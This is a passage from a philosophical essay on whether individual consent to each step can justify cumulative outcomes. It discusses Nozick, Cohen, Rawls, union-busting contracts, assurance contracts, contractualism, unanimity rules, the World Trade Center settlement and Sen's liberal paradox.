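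Cohen's other objection concerns people who never went to a game. Nozick says they can't complain because their own shares haven't changed. Cohen answers that what a person can do with her share depends partly on what other people have. Suppose everyone has $10,000 in D1, so any resident could win a lakeside house at auction. After the season, Chamberlain has about $260,000. A woman who stayed home still has her $10,000, but she can no longer get the house if he wants it.

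Nozick would say that she was entitled to her money but not to a chance of getting the house. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* describes a similar example he gave about his own marriage. His wife's choice of him deprived her other suitors of her company, but it didn't violate their rights, because none of them had a right to marry her. This is a good reply about the house, because if being outbid were an injustice, almost every purchase of something scarce would wrong somebody.

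Cohen therefore has to say which losses matter, and he is mainly concerned with power. Losing a house at auction is very different from needing a job in a town where one man owns all the businesses. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, which contains his reply to Nozick, he argues that a history of market transactions can leave most people forced to work for someone else, with the same formal rights as everyone else but much less power to use them. Nozick's example involves nothing like this, since a single rich athlete may have little control over other people's lives. Cohen's objection gets stronger as fortunes grow and pass to the next generation.

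Cohen also includes people who haven't been born yet, and Nozick's reply works less well for them. Nozick can't tell a girl born twenty years after the season that she still has her share, because she never had one. If D1 had lasted, she would have grown up among equals. Instead, what she starts with depends on what her parents have and choose to give her. Nozick would say she has no claim to anything more, because the people who own things are entitled to decide who gets them.

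She can complain that she has a worse start in life than other children alive now, whatever would have happened otherwise. She doesn't need to claim that the ticket sales made her worse off, which would be difficult because, as we saw with the trams, she might never have been born if people had acted differently. If her complaint is good, a result reached through honest steps can still be unjust to her.

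### Rawls on background justice

In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (Rawls 1978), John Rawls argues that many separate agreements, each fair on its own, can also gradually undermine the conditions people need to make free and fair agreements, such as a reasonably even distribution of wealth and opportunity. This can happen even if nobody acts unfairly. It is one of his reasons for thinking that a theory of justice should begin with what he calls the basic structure, which is a society's major institutions, such as its constitution, forms of property and economic organization.

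For example, a valley might start with a hundred family farms of about the same size. Whenever a family wants to retire or move away, it sells to the highest bidder, who pays a good price and doesn't lie or threaten anyone. Forty years later, one family owns ninety-five of the farms, and most people in the valley work for it. In the early years, a worker who didn't like one farmer's wages could go to any of ninety-nine others. Now she has to accept the family's terms or move away. The later agreements are less fair than the early ones, but no single sale caused the change.

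Luck alone can have this effect. Suppose two neighbors with $100 each repeatedly bet on a fair coin, and the stake is always a fifth of what the poorer one has. The first bet is for $20 and leaves them with $120 and $80. If the loser wins the next bet, which is for $16, they have $104 and $96, so they aren't even although each has won once. If they keep playing, one of them will almost certainly end up with nearly all of the $200, even though every bet was fair and both agreed to it.

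The example doesn't show that real economies work this way. People can divide their land among several children, and new firms can take business from old ones. Rawls thought that without correction economies would usually move away from fairness, an empirical claim that could be wrong in some times and places. For his argument to work, this must happen often enough to justify institutions that correct for it.

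Rawls leaves it to institutions, such as inheritance taxes, to prevent the erosion by keeping the background fair. Buyers and sellers follow simple rules, such as not using force or fraud. A family selling its farm can't know how hundreds of other sales will turn out, so it couldn't follow a rule that required it to find out. Hodgson (2012) explains in *Why the Basic Structure?* that, under this division, people can do what justice requires by obeying the rules and doing what is needed to sustain the institutions. They don't have to use each purchase or job to help the worst off.

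In a later book, Rawls compared this to the draft in professional basketball, where the weakest teams get the first choice of new players. The draft keeps the teams evenly matched. Without it, a few seasons could leave one team so strong that the games were no longer worth playing, even if no team had cheated.

Hodgson adds that being born into a society is like being born in the middle of a game that you can't opt out of. This helps explain why the girl born after Chamberlain's season might have a claim that the spectators don't. They agreed to the payments, whereas she has to live with rules and holdings that were there before her.

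For Rawls, a fair background can be unequal. His difference principle requires inequalities in wealth to benefit the worst-off members of society as much as possible. If everyone would have 10 under equal shares, but an unequal system would give some people 20 and nobody less than 15, he prefers the unequal system. So he could let Chamberlain get rich if the rules that allow it also do the most for the worst-off.

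Many people think the difference principle gives too much weight to the worst off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* objects that it would favor a world where 7 billion people each have $366 a year over one where one person has $365 and everyone else has $80,000. But the argument about the valley doesn't depend on this principle. The farm sales could still violate a much weaker standard, such as that everyone should have a decent alternative to any job offer.

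### Who corrects the result

Nozick's arguments against patterns also apply to Rawls's corrections. He says it is unrealistic to expect people to preserve a pattern voluntarily, partly because they can't know which of their acts will upset it. Rawls agrees, so he gives the job to institutions. Officials don't know which farm sale made the valley unfair either, if any single sale did, but to tax large inheritances they only need to know how much each heir receives.

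Nozick also has a moral objection to such taxes. He thinks taxing earnings from labor is "on a par with forced labor". He asks why the government may take money from a man who works extra hours to pay for a movie if it may not make a man who enjoys sunsets work extra hours for the needy. An inheritance tax doesn't take anyone's wages directly, but on Nozick's view it still interferes with the right to give away what you own. Whether it does depends on the second premise of the Chamberlain argument, because if people's property was always subject to the tax, the government isn't taking something that was fully theirs.

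The practical danger that power to correct holdings will be misused is harder to dismiss. Suppose the people of the valley set up a land board that can forbid sales to anyone who already owns too much. The board now has power over all hundred farms, and the richest family has a strong reason to get its friends appointed. A government strong enough to break up private fortunes could also ruin its critics. Rawls gives equal basic liberties priority over his economic principles, which limits what a government may do to correct holdings but doesn't ensure that officials respect the limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick still held in 2001 that a society should use force only to make people respect one another's negative rights (rights against interference).

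Still, this is a reason to choose corrections carefully, not to avoid them all. A general tax gives officials less discretion than a board that approves each sale. Doing nothing is also risky, since a family that owns ninety-five of a hundred farms may control the local government anyway.

Cohen thought that Rawls relied too much on institutions. In *Where the Action Is*, he gives the example of families in which both spouses have jobs but the wife does most of the housework. The law may treat men and women exactly alike, but the expectation that wives will do this work persists because people keep acting on it, and each couple that conforms adds to the pressure on others. Rawls says that the basic structure of society matters most for justice because it affects people's lives so deeply. Cohen replies that ordinary habits can affect them just as deeply, so principles of justice must apply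 to the pattern of people's everyday choices as well as to the laws.

Cohen argues that a pattern can be very unjust without the people who take part in it being correspondingly unjust, because going against what everyone around them expects can be very hard. The injustice of the custom therefore doesn't mean that every husband who follows it is to blame. Some husbands did change in response to feminist criticism, which made it easier for others to follow. So the pattern can improve the same way it developed, one choice at a time, without giving the state more power. But this may be slow, and informal pressure can restrict people's freedom too.

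### What consent can do by itself

None of the three thinks that a just outcome needs everyone's consent. Rawls and Cohen object to the valley's outcome because some people now have too much power over others, not because nobody voted for it. They could make the same objection even if the residents had voted for it, at least on behalf of the children.

Rawls and Nozick disagree about what people's agreements can justify. Suppose a woman signs a contract to work for the family that owns ninety-five farms, because her only alternative is to leave the valley. Nozick thinks her agreement makes the arrangement legitimate if the family bought the land honestly and the proviso isn't violated. Rawls would ask whether the conditions under which she agreed were fair, much as Peter argued that choosing from a set of options doesn't show that you accept the set. Those conditions may once have been fair,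 and the sales that changed them may all have been voluntary. Rawls thinks agreements make an arrangement fair only if the background conditions are fair, and that a long series of agreements can make those conditions unfair.

Her contract can still be binding, like the last baker's agreement with her assistant. Rawls's argument supports changing the rules for owning, inheriting and selling land in the valley from now on, preferably before one family has bought most of it.

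## Extending individual consent to cover results

Rawls would judge the valley by whether its background conditions are fair, regardless of what its residents signed. Someone who gives consent a larger role might prefer to seek individuals' agreement to the result as well as the steps. We could tell people what the steps will add up to, let them make their agreement depend on what others do, let them withdraw it later, or ask which rules they would have good reason to reject.

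Neeman's union example is a hard test for all of these. Each worker gains 90 cents by taking the employer's dollar and signing away her membership, but her signature costs every colleague 10 cents. If all 1,000 sign, each ends up with $1 instead of $100.

### Telling people the total

Suppose the law makes the employer print a warning on every contract: "If you and all your colleagues sign, each of you will be $99 a year worse off." A worker who believes the warning will still sign, because even if everyone else signs, she will have $1 by signing and only 10 cents by refusing. The warning describes what happens if all 1,000 workers sign, but she controls only her own signature. Neeman's model already assumes that the workers know all this, so ignorance can't be the cause of their loss.

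A warning is more useful to someone who can prevent the result alone, such as the self-torturer. It might also help the workers indirectly. A worker who cares about her colleagues would learn that her dollar costs them $99.90, and several workers who read the warning might call a meeting.

Telling people what others are doing can also make things worse. Suppose the union survives only if at least 500 workers refuse, and the employer posts a running count of signatures. If the count shows that one more signature would end the union, the next worker has a strong reason to refuse. But if 600 have already signed, the remaining workers can see that refusing is pointless.

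Cashman's *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) finds a similar limit in a model of people who hold a controversial view. A survey may show them that many colleagues agree, but each may still prefer to stay silent unless the others speak too. Everyone speaking and almost everyone staying silent can both be stable outcomes, even with the same information.

Once warned, a worker can no longer complain that the employer misled her, but she has still agreed only to give up her own membership. The employer might even welcome the rule, because it would protect him from complaints without reducing the number of workers who sign.

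### Consent that depends on what others do

People often attach conditions to their consent. Chadha (2021), in *Conditional Consent*, distinguishes two ways of doing this. A patient who agrees to an examination with a medical instrument limits the scope of her consent to that act. The other way is to make consent depend on something else. Suppose Aliyah tells Beau that if he visits his mother on Wednesday, she consents to his entering her apartment on Friday. Chadha thinks Aliyah can set this condition even though she may have no claim over whether he visits his mother. If he doesn't go, she hasn't consented to anything.

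A worker could use the second kind of condition. She has no claim over her colleagues' memberships, but she could agree to give up her own only if no more than ten workers sign in total. At ten signatures, each signer still has $100. Her agreement lapses if an eleventh worker signs.

This keeps her from agreeing to take part in the union's collapse but doesn't prevent the collapse. If the other 999 sign without conditions, she is left with 10 cents instead of $1. Conditions can change the result only if many people's conditions refer to one another.

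An assurance contract extends individual consent to cover results by collecting pledges that take effect only if enough people make them. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains it with the example of a town that will flood unless the residents build a dike six feet high. Someone who works on the dike while the others stay at home wastes 100 units of effort. If everyone helps, each person has 900, but someone who stays at home while the others build it has 950. So a resident has two reasons not to help, the fear of wasting her effort and the hope that others will do the work.

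If the mayor promises to start only when enough people turn up, nobody will waste any effort, but a resident who stays at home still gets 950. If he promises to start only when everyone turns up, a resident who stays at home causes the flood, so she has to choose between 900 and nothing.

The workers could try the same thing before the employer makes his offers. Each pledges to refuse his dollar, and the pledge binds them only if enough workers make it. Assume that any worker the pledge doesn't bind will sign his contract.

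| Pledges needed | Other workers who pledge | She has if she pledges | She has if she holds out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 999 | $100.00 | $1.00 |
| 900 | 899 | $90.00 | $1.00 |
| 900 | 900 | $90.10 | $91.00 |
| 900 | 999 | $100.00 | $100.90 |

If the pledge requires all 1,000 workers, one refusal defeats it, so nobody can take the employer's dollar while the others save the union. If it requires only 900, a worker who expects at least 900 others to pledge does better by not pledging.

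The stricter pledge is fragile, though. Even if each worker is 99.9% likely to pledge, there is only about a 37% chance that all of them will. The employer could also save about $99,000 by paying one worker $100 to refuse, which would ruin the pledge. And as Tabarrok points out, pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If pledging takes any trouble, a worker who expects someone else to refuse has no reason to pledge.

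The looser pledge can still work if some workers refuse, but it can fail if workers are too confident that others will pledge. Suppose a worker thinks each colleague has a 90% chance of pledging. There is about a 4% chance that exactly 899 of them will, in which case her pledge saves the union. Pledging is then worth about $3.70 to her on average, so she should pledge. If she thinks the chance is 92%, her pledge would be decisive only about once in 300 times and is worth about 30 cents, so she should hold out for the extra 90 cents.

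Tabarrok's solution is to pay people when the contract fails. Suppose an organiser promises $5 to everyone who pledges if fewer than 1,000 people do. A worker whose colleagues all pledge gets $100 by pledging and $1 by holding out. If any of them refuses, she gets an extra $5 for having pledged. Pledging is now better for her whatever the others do. According to Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found that such contracts get people to provide more public goods.

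But a single refusal would cost the organiser $4,995, and the employer has every reason to arrange one. Workers also differ. One who retires next month may not care about the union at all, and the organiser can't tell who she is. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's private valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and an organiser who maximises profit in a large group sets terms that succeed only half the time. The essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* gives a similar reason to doubt that these contracts can raise large sums, since it is hard to find many people who all value something above a given amount.

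Some workers might want to pledge but fear what the employer will do to them if few others join. Cashman proposes keeping the signatures secret until enough people have signed, and destroying the list if too few ever do. He suggests using this to recruit a union's organising committee. In his model it works only if some committed people will sign regardless, and if a group of the required size is safer than a small one. Even then the improvement can be modest. In his main example, people speak openly once conditions reach 0.643 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sign the secret list at 0.618. If the names of a failed group leak, the advantage disappears.

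Secrecy removes the fear of exposure but not the temptation to free-ride. Cashman assumes that people want to join a group once it is large enough, whereas each of Neeman's workers would rather take the dollar and let the others refuse it.

### Sharing data only with people who protect it

Holding out is less tempting if people who don't join also miss the benefit. Tabarrok shows that if the organiser can exclude non-pledgers from the benefit, and pays pledgers when the contract fails, everyone should pledge, regardless of how many pledges the contract needs. The union can't keep the union wage from workers who don't join, because the employer guarantees it to those who sign his contract. Friends on a social network can exclude people more easily, because they can stop sharing with anyone who is careless.

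*Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent* (Lovato, Allard and colleagues, 2022) proposes a privacy setting based on this idea. At level 0, a user shares her data with all her contacts and lets outside apps see it. At level 1, she still shares with all her contacts but keeps the apps out. At level 2, she shares only with contacts who are at level 1 or above, so her consent to sharing with a contact depends on what that contact permits.

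They simulated this with anonymised records of real Facebook friendships. A snooping company controlled 1% of the level 0 accounts and could work out information about anyone within two links of them. With ordinary settings, it could observe at least 90% of users. When a third of all users chose level 2 and the rest stayed at level 0, close to half of all accounts escaped observation, although the settings blocked only about 22% of the data flowing between users. Some people at level 0 also escaped because their friends' settings protected them.

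Unlike the workers' pledge, this doesn't need everyone, or even a majority. A user who stays at level 0 also stops seeing what her more careful friends post. But one careless contact can be enough to expose someone. When Lovato and colleagues gave everybody accounts on two platforms, a large protected group appeared only if at least about 90% of the level 2 users kept the same setting on both.

The simulation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that popular users choose the same settings as everyone else and that all users share similar amounts of data. No setting stops a friend from telling someone what she knows. Still, the model shows that people can sometimes control a combined result by coordinating with the few people they deal with directly. The workers can't do this, because each signature weakens the union for all of them equally.

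### Consent that people can take back

A person who can't foresee a result when she consents might still be safe if she can withdraw her consent once she sees it coming. In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) asks why consent is revocable. In his example, Alfred arranges for a friend to pierce his ear and then loses his nerve. The friend knows that Alfred will later regret backing out, but still isn't permitted to pierce it.

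Alfred made both the earlier and the later decision himself, so respect for his autonomy doesn't explain why his friend must follow the later one. Dougherty instead compares the rule we have with a rule that makes the first consent final. A final rule would help people commit themselves, but it would also make their mistakes much worse. A man who had given his boyfriend permission to enter his home at any time couldn't keep him out after they became enemies. Asking someone what she wants now is also usually easier than establishing exactly what she agreed to last week.

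Unlike consent, promises can't be taken back at will. Dougherty thinks a contract should bind a person who has little to lose by keeping it when the other side relies heavily on it, as when a landlord leases out a flat.

Suppose the employer's contract lets any worker return her dollar and rejoin the union. Once everyone has signed, a worker who does this gives up $1 to gain 10 cents, so nobody does. A right to withdraw individually gives the workers the same choice they had at the start, and they will make it the same way. They would have to withdraw together, perhaps by making another pledge.

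That pledge must itself be hard to withdraw from, or each worker will leave it to collect her 90 cents. Dougherty's test supports making the pledge binding, because each worker's colleagues rely on it and she loses only 90 cents by keeping it. But the test also seems to support enforcing an employer's contract with a worker, if we consider one contract at a time. The employer relies on the worker's promise, and she is 90 cents better off keeping it than leaving it on her own. We can see what the workers have to lose only when we consider all 1,000 contracts together.

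Withdrawing consent also helps only if the workers still have a union to return to. If the union has closed its office and lost its staff, the workers can all cancel their contracts and still have no union. Suppose keeping a small office open would cost $2,000 a year, or $2 per worker. If it lets them recover $99 each, it is a good deal even if the chance of using it is only one in twenty each year. But every worker would like the others to pay for the office, so they need some way to share the cost before the union fails.

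A town that keeps the land under a closed railway can reopen the line much more cheaply than one that has sold the land for housing. In general, people can prevent lock-in more easily if they decide what to preserve before the alternatives are gone.

A right to withdraw is also useless to people who no longer want to use it. Dougherty discusses a case by Andy Egan in which the sirens' song leaves Odysseus calm and rational but makes him want to stay and listen for the rest of his life. He had told his sailors beforehand not to untie him. Dougherty thinks they must now untie him, but an audience of philosophers voted 27 to 10 that they may keep him tied up. Dougherty's view seems more convincing, since the sailors would otherwise be holding a rational adult against his will. But it means that a process that changes what people want can remove their main protection against it.

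### What people could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. This test doesn't require anyone's actual agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on this view, called contractualism, we treat people according to principles that we can describe them as having authorised. Unlike Posner's account of hypothetical consent, Scanlon's doesn't infer what people accept from what they buy.

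The test can cover cumulative outcomes because principles are general. One example is the principle that employers may pay workers individually to give up their union. If everyone may act on it, each worker ends up with $1 instead of $100. She can therefore object to losing $99, not just to the 10 cents she loses from any one signature.

The test lets her object to the total, but whether her objection succeeds depends on the objections to banning such offers. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time and doesn't add up small losses to different people. If one man owns the company, a ban costs him $99,000 a year, far more than the $99 each worker loses without one. She would have to argue that $99 matters more to her than $99,000 does to him, or that he has no fair claim to money he gets this way. If the company has a thousand shareholders, a ban costs each of them only $99 too.

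A worker who wants to sign could also propose a narrower principle, that one person may sign when her signature costs nobody else more than 10 cents. Forbidding her to sign would cost her 90 cents, more than any colleague loses if she signs, so it seems nobody could reasonably reject this principle. But her colleagues can reject it if we judge principles by what happens when everyone follows them, because all the workers end up with $1 when each of them uses it.

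She may reply that her colleagues will sign whatever she does, so her refusal won't save the union even if the principle is a bad one. Nefsky argues that several general non-consequentialist moral theories face this problem of acts that make no difference, just as consequentialist theories do. Contractualism probably gives a stronger reason for a rule against the employer's offers than for one worker to refuse when nobody else will.

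Contractualists also disagree about whether to judge people's objections before or after the results are known. Suppose the union also keeps the machines safe, and without it one of the 1,000 workers will lose a hand, though nobody can predict which one. The employer now offers each of them $500. Beforehand, each worker may think that an extra $400 is worth a one-in-a-thousand risk. Afterwards, one worker has lost a hand so that the others could each have $400, and his objection is much stronger than any of theirs.

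Judging afterwards gives weight to his injury, but it seems to forbid too much. Delivering food by truck will eventually kill somebody, and that person loses more than any shopper gains. The chapter *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* also calls it paradoxical for an act's wrongness to depend on how the act turned out. Judging by expected losses avoids the paradox, but the chapter argues that it creates equally serious problems and works only in a few artificial cases. Jussi Suikkanen proposes counting both actual harms and the risks people have to live with.

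For a long series of steps, whether we judge each step or the whole series may matter more than when we judge. Suppose a worker is offered a thousand dangerous jobs in turn, each with a 0.1% chance of killing her and pay that makes the risk worthwhile. Each job is acceptable when judged in advance, but if she takes them all, she has about a 63% chance of dying. To see this in advance, we would have to judge the series as a whole.

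### Whether hypothetical consent is consent

If a stranger takes your car without asking, he has taken it without your permission, even if you would have had no good reason to refuse him. Similarly, showing that the workers couldn't reasonably reject the employer's offers wouldn't show that they had agreed to lose their union.

This objection is right, but contractualism may not need to replace actual consent, because it can help explain which claims people have. If each worker could reasonably reject a principle that allowed these offers, she has a claim that the employer not make them to her or to her colleagues. A colleague who signs can waive only her own claim. The employer would therefore need all 1,000 workers to agree before he could buy even one membership, which is close to asking them together whether they want to keep the union.

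That would give someone a claim over the whole result, which nobody seemed to have in the earlier cases. But the worker has this claim because of her loss, so critics may ask why we need to mention rejection at all. If losing $99 unfairly makes it reasonable to reject the principle, perhaps the unfair loss already explains what is wrong. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* lists this charge of redundancy among the main objections to the theory.

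If the critics are right, contractualism is really a theory of fairness. It would keep one idea that makes consent attractive, which is that we must be able to justify our actions to each person separately. We couldn't tell the worker who lost his hand that his injury was acceptable merely because the others' gains added up to more.

Scanlon's test can't do much for the villager whose neighbours all sold their houses to the hotel company. She is no worse off, and a principle that stopped people from selling their own homes would be easy to reject, so the sales probably pass. But she complained that nobody had asked the residents whether to end the village, and the test doesn't require anyone to ask them.

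## Group decisions and legal limits on individual consent

No household could consent to the end of the village by selling its own house, but perhaps all forty could have consented together. Someone would have had to ask them whether to end the village, and they would have needed a rule for combining their answers into one decision.

### Requiring everyone to agree

The strictest rule is unanimity. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed it for public spending in 1896, in an essay translated as *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (Wicksell 1958). Suppose a bridge costs $900 and is worth $600 to Ana, $400 to Bo and $100 to Cy. If they each pay $300, Cy loses $200, so he votes no. But if Ana pays $500, Bo $330 and Cy $70, each pays less than the bridge is worth to them, so they can all vote yes. If the bridge were worth less than $900 to the three together, no division of the cost would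 win every vote. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) explains that Wicksell saw unanimity as a way to guarantee people benefits in proportion to their taxes.

Blankart (1998) points out in *Was Knut Wicksell a conservative or a radical?* that Wicksell combined a rule letting anyone block a tax with a general right to vote and proportional representation. The voting reforms would have helped to shift taxes from the poor to the rich, although the veto alone may seem to favor the rich. Wicksell also thought the rule was fair only if property was fairly distributed to begin with, because otherwise a family living on stolen land could veto giving it back.

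Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes two meanings of *unanimity*. It can mean that any people who agree on something may go ahead, or that the whole community must authorise whatever anyone does. The village sales were unanimous in the first sense, since every buyer and seller agreed. The villager who objects to them must rely on the second sense, which would give each household a veto over its neighbours' sales.

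*The Calculus of Consent*, a 1962 book by the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, looks for unanimous agreement on the rules for making decisions instead of on each decision. In their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that everyone would want unanimity if reaching agreement cost nothing. Under any other rule, a person may lose a vote and have to bear the result without compensation. They treat this as an external cost, like smoke from a factory. But bargaining until everybody agrees uses up time and money, and the cost rises quickly as more people have to agree. Someone choosing a rule would therefore add the two costs together. Suppose she expects these costs per year:

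| Share who must agree | Losses from votes that go against her | Cost of reaching decisions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just over half | $40 | $5 | $45 |
| Three-quarters | $15 | $10 | $25 |
| Everyone | $0 | $60 | $60 |

She would choose the three-quarters rule. If everyone else expects similar costs, they can all agree to it, even though they know some later decisions will go against them.

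This argument assumes that people choosing the rules don't know which side they will be on later. Someone who knows she will always be in the minority has good reason to insist on a veto. Most people also never had a chance to accept or refuse the constitution they live under, so the argument shows only hypothetical consent, like Posner's.

Rae (1975), a political scientist, goes further and argues that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. The village example makes this plausible. Suppose thirty-nine households want to sell and one wants the village to continue. If the sales need everyone's agreement, the thirty-nine have to live with a result they didn't agree to either.

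### The World Trade Center settlement

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, more than 10,000 rescue and cleanup workers sued New York City over illnesses they developed after working in the ruins. In *Governing the Anticommons in Aggregate Litigation*, Rave (2013) uses their 2010 settlement to show how much money plaintiffs can lose when some of them don't sign. The defendant agreed to pay $625 million if 95% of the plaintiffs accepted. Each additional percentage point up to 98% would add $12.5 million, and each tenth of a point after that would add $1.25 million. The plaintiffs could also get up to $25 million later if lawsuits from people outside the settlement didn't cost too much. If everyone signed, the total could reach $712.5 million.

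With 10,000 plaintiffs, this comes to about $66,000 for each of the first 9,500 signatures and $175,000 for each of the last 500. Defendants often pay extra to end all the lawsuits at once, partly because the people with the strongest claims are the most likely to stay out of a settlement. They also avoid preparing for trial against a handful of people, which can be disproportionately expensive.

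By the deadline, 95.1% had signed, so the plaintiffs missed out on up to $87.5 million. Rave explains that people may refuse such a deal because they sincerely think their claim is worth more, or because they hope to get a larger share in return for signing. The two motives are very hard to tell apart, since someone who is bargaining will say that she sincerely objects.

Most of the missing plaintiffs may have failed to respond rather than refused. The court later dismissed the claims of several hundred who hadn't responded, which raised the participation rate to 99.4%. If the number who had signed stayed the same, nearly nine in ten of the missing plaintiffs were unresponsive. In 2013 the defendants were still disputing whether the higher rate should count towards the bonus. As with the workers' pledge, a large group can fail to reach unanimity even if nobody is greedy or stubborn.

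The American Law Institute, which recommends legal reforms, has proposed letting plaintiffs who share a lawyer agree in advance that a large majority can accept a settlement for all of them. A court would then check that the settlement was fair. This resembles what Buchanan and Tullock described, except that the plaintiffs would actually agree to the rule.

American courts have refused to enforce such agreements. In *Abbott v. Kidder Peabody*, more than 200 investors suing the same company had signed a contract that let an elected committee decide whether to settle. The company tried to settle with them one at a time, but they repeatedly chose to stay with the group, so the company asked the court to strike down the contract. The court found that the investors had agreed "freely and voluntarily", but it sided with the company. Legal ethics rules require each client to approve a group settlement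 after seeing all its terms, and clients can't give up that right in advance.

Critics of the Institute's proposal say that clients can't properly consent to a group decision before they know what the offer is or how their interests will conflict. This seems too strict as a general view of consent. The lottery buyer doesn't know the result of the draw, but she knows what kind of risk she is taking. A plaintiff can understand that she may get less than she wants if most of the others vote to settle. It is harder for her to foresee that her lawyer may favour the majority in dividing the money, to finish the case and collect his fee. Rave thinks fair procedures for dividing the money can deal with this danger without giving every plaintiff a veto.

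### What a majority can do for the workers

The workers in the union example could also take a vote. Suppose the union is worth nothing to ten of the 1,000 workers, perhaps because they are about to retire, but is still worth up to $100 to each of the other 990. All 1,000 will still sign for the employer's dollar if asked one at a time. But suppose they first hold a binding vote on a rule that nobody may sign. The 990 vote yes, because they are now choosing between $100 with the rule and $1 without it. The ten vote no, because the rule would only lose them the dollar. The rule passes, which leaves the 990 better off by a total of $98,010 and the ten worse off by a total of $10.

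The majority could let the ten sign, but ten signatures would weaken the union by 1%, costing the others $990. It would be cheaper to pay the ten instead. If each of the 990 gave two cents, each of the ten would get $1.98, and everyone would be better off than if everyone had signed. *The Rule of Unanimity* recommends such compensation because it can win everyone's agreement to a proposal that would otherwise help some people and harm others.

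With a veto, however, any one of the ten could demand far more than $1.98, since the others have $98,010 to gain. Workers who benefit from the union could also pretend they don't. A majority vote avoids both problems because it doesn't need the ten workers' agreement.

This makes it hard to say that the ten consented. They voted only to try to stop the rule, and it would have bound them even if they hadn't voted. Similarly, the man on Hume's ship doesn't agree to the voyage by asking the captain to turn round.

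If the ten had earlier joined an association that decides by majority vote, and could easily have stayed out, they consented to the procedure and have no complaint merely because a vote went against them. But agreeing to accept the results of votes is different from agreeing to this result. If they had to join to keep their jobs, even their agreement to the procedure is weak evidence that they thought it fair.

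Political scientists also speak of "losers' consent", meaning that the losing side accepts an election result as binding. Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, describe it as part of a bargain in which each party accepts some defeats in exchange for peaceful changes of power. This bargain offers much less to ten workers who will lose every vote about the union than to people who expect to win sometimes.

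It seems more honest to say that the vote overrides the ten, and that this is justified because they lose so little and the others would lose so much. The size of the majority alone can't justify it, because 510 workers could also outvote the other 490 to pass a rule that gained each of the 510 a dollar and cost each of the 490 $99.

The 990, by contrast, have agreed to the result in a way that nobody does by signing a contract with the employer, because they voted on what should happen to the union as a whole. A vote on the village would similarly have answered the villager's complaint that nobody had asked the residents. But if 21 households had voted to keep the village, the other 19 could no longer have sold their own homes. That is a much heavier burden than losing a dollar, and many people would say that a majority has no right to impose it.

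### Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen starts from the common objection that majority decisions are illiberal. One natural response is to let people decide their own affairs and let the group decide the rest. Sen showed that even very limited rights of this kind can conflict with a preference that everyone shares.

In Sen's example, two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but he would rather make Prude read it.

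| | Prude | Lewd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If each man decides only whether to read the book himself, Prude refuses and Lewd reads it, though both would have preferred Prude to read it instead of Lewd.

No other ranking of the outcomes for the two of them avoids the problem. Respecting Prude's choice about his own reading means ranking "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". Respecting Lewd's choice means ranking "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Respecting what they both want means ranking "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it". These three rankings form a circle, so every outcome has another ranked above it. Sen proved that no method of social choice can work for all possible preferences, always respect unanimous preferences, and also let at least two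 people each decide even one matter of their own.

Sen concluded that someone who values liberty may have to reject an outcome that everyone prefers. The philosopher Allan Gibbard instead proposed letting people trade their rights. Karni explains in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* that Gibbard treats a person's rights over outcomes as alienable, meaning that the person can give them up. Prude could then promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would prefer the result.

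But each man will want to break this promise, because Prude would rather not read the book and Lewd would rather read it. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) objects that the state would have to enforce the deal and could punish Lewd for reading the book a week later. The two men were free to choose their own reading before the deal, but afterwards a court would decide what they may read.

Trading rights also helps Prude and Lewd only because everyone affected is a party to the deal. The employer's contracts are trades of rights too, but each involves just two people and harms the other 999 workers. To follow Gibbard's solution, all 1,000 workers would have to sign a single agreement with one another, and any of them could hold out.

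In a passage quoted by the economist Mezzetti, Nozick answers that people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and society can choose only among the possibilities that remain. On this view, rights don't rank outcomes. Once Lewd has decided to read the book and Prude has decided not to, society has nothing left to decide about the book.

This removes the contradiction, although both men may still wish things had turned out differently. Nozick also seems right that their shared preference doesn't authorise anyone to change the result, because even a preference that everyone shares is not consent. Prude would rather read the book himself than have Lewd read it, but he hasn't given anyone permission to make him read it.

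Saari and Petron (2019) suggest that circles like this one show where people's choices cause difficulties for others. One of their solutions is to let a person decide a matter only if his choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on anyone else. This fits the union example well, because each signature costs other workers $99.90. It works less well for the book, because Prude could take away Lewd's right to read it by hating the idea enough. We would still need to say which kinds of harm count, and other people's lost wages seem a better reason to restrict someone's choice than their disapproval of what he reads.

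### Rights that people can't give up

The law sometimes prevents people from giving up a right, even if they want to. A worker can sign a yellow-dog contract, promising not to join a union, but since 1932 she has remained legally free to join one anyway. Such rules may seem paternalistic because they override a person's judgement about what is good for her. If an adult prefers extra money to the option of joining a union, it is hard to see why Congress should stop her from making a binding promise not to join.

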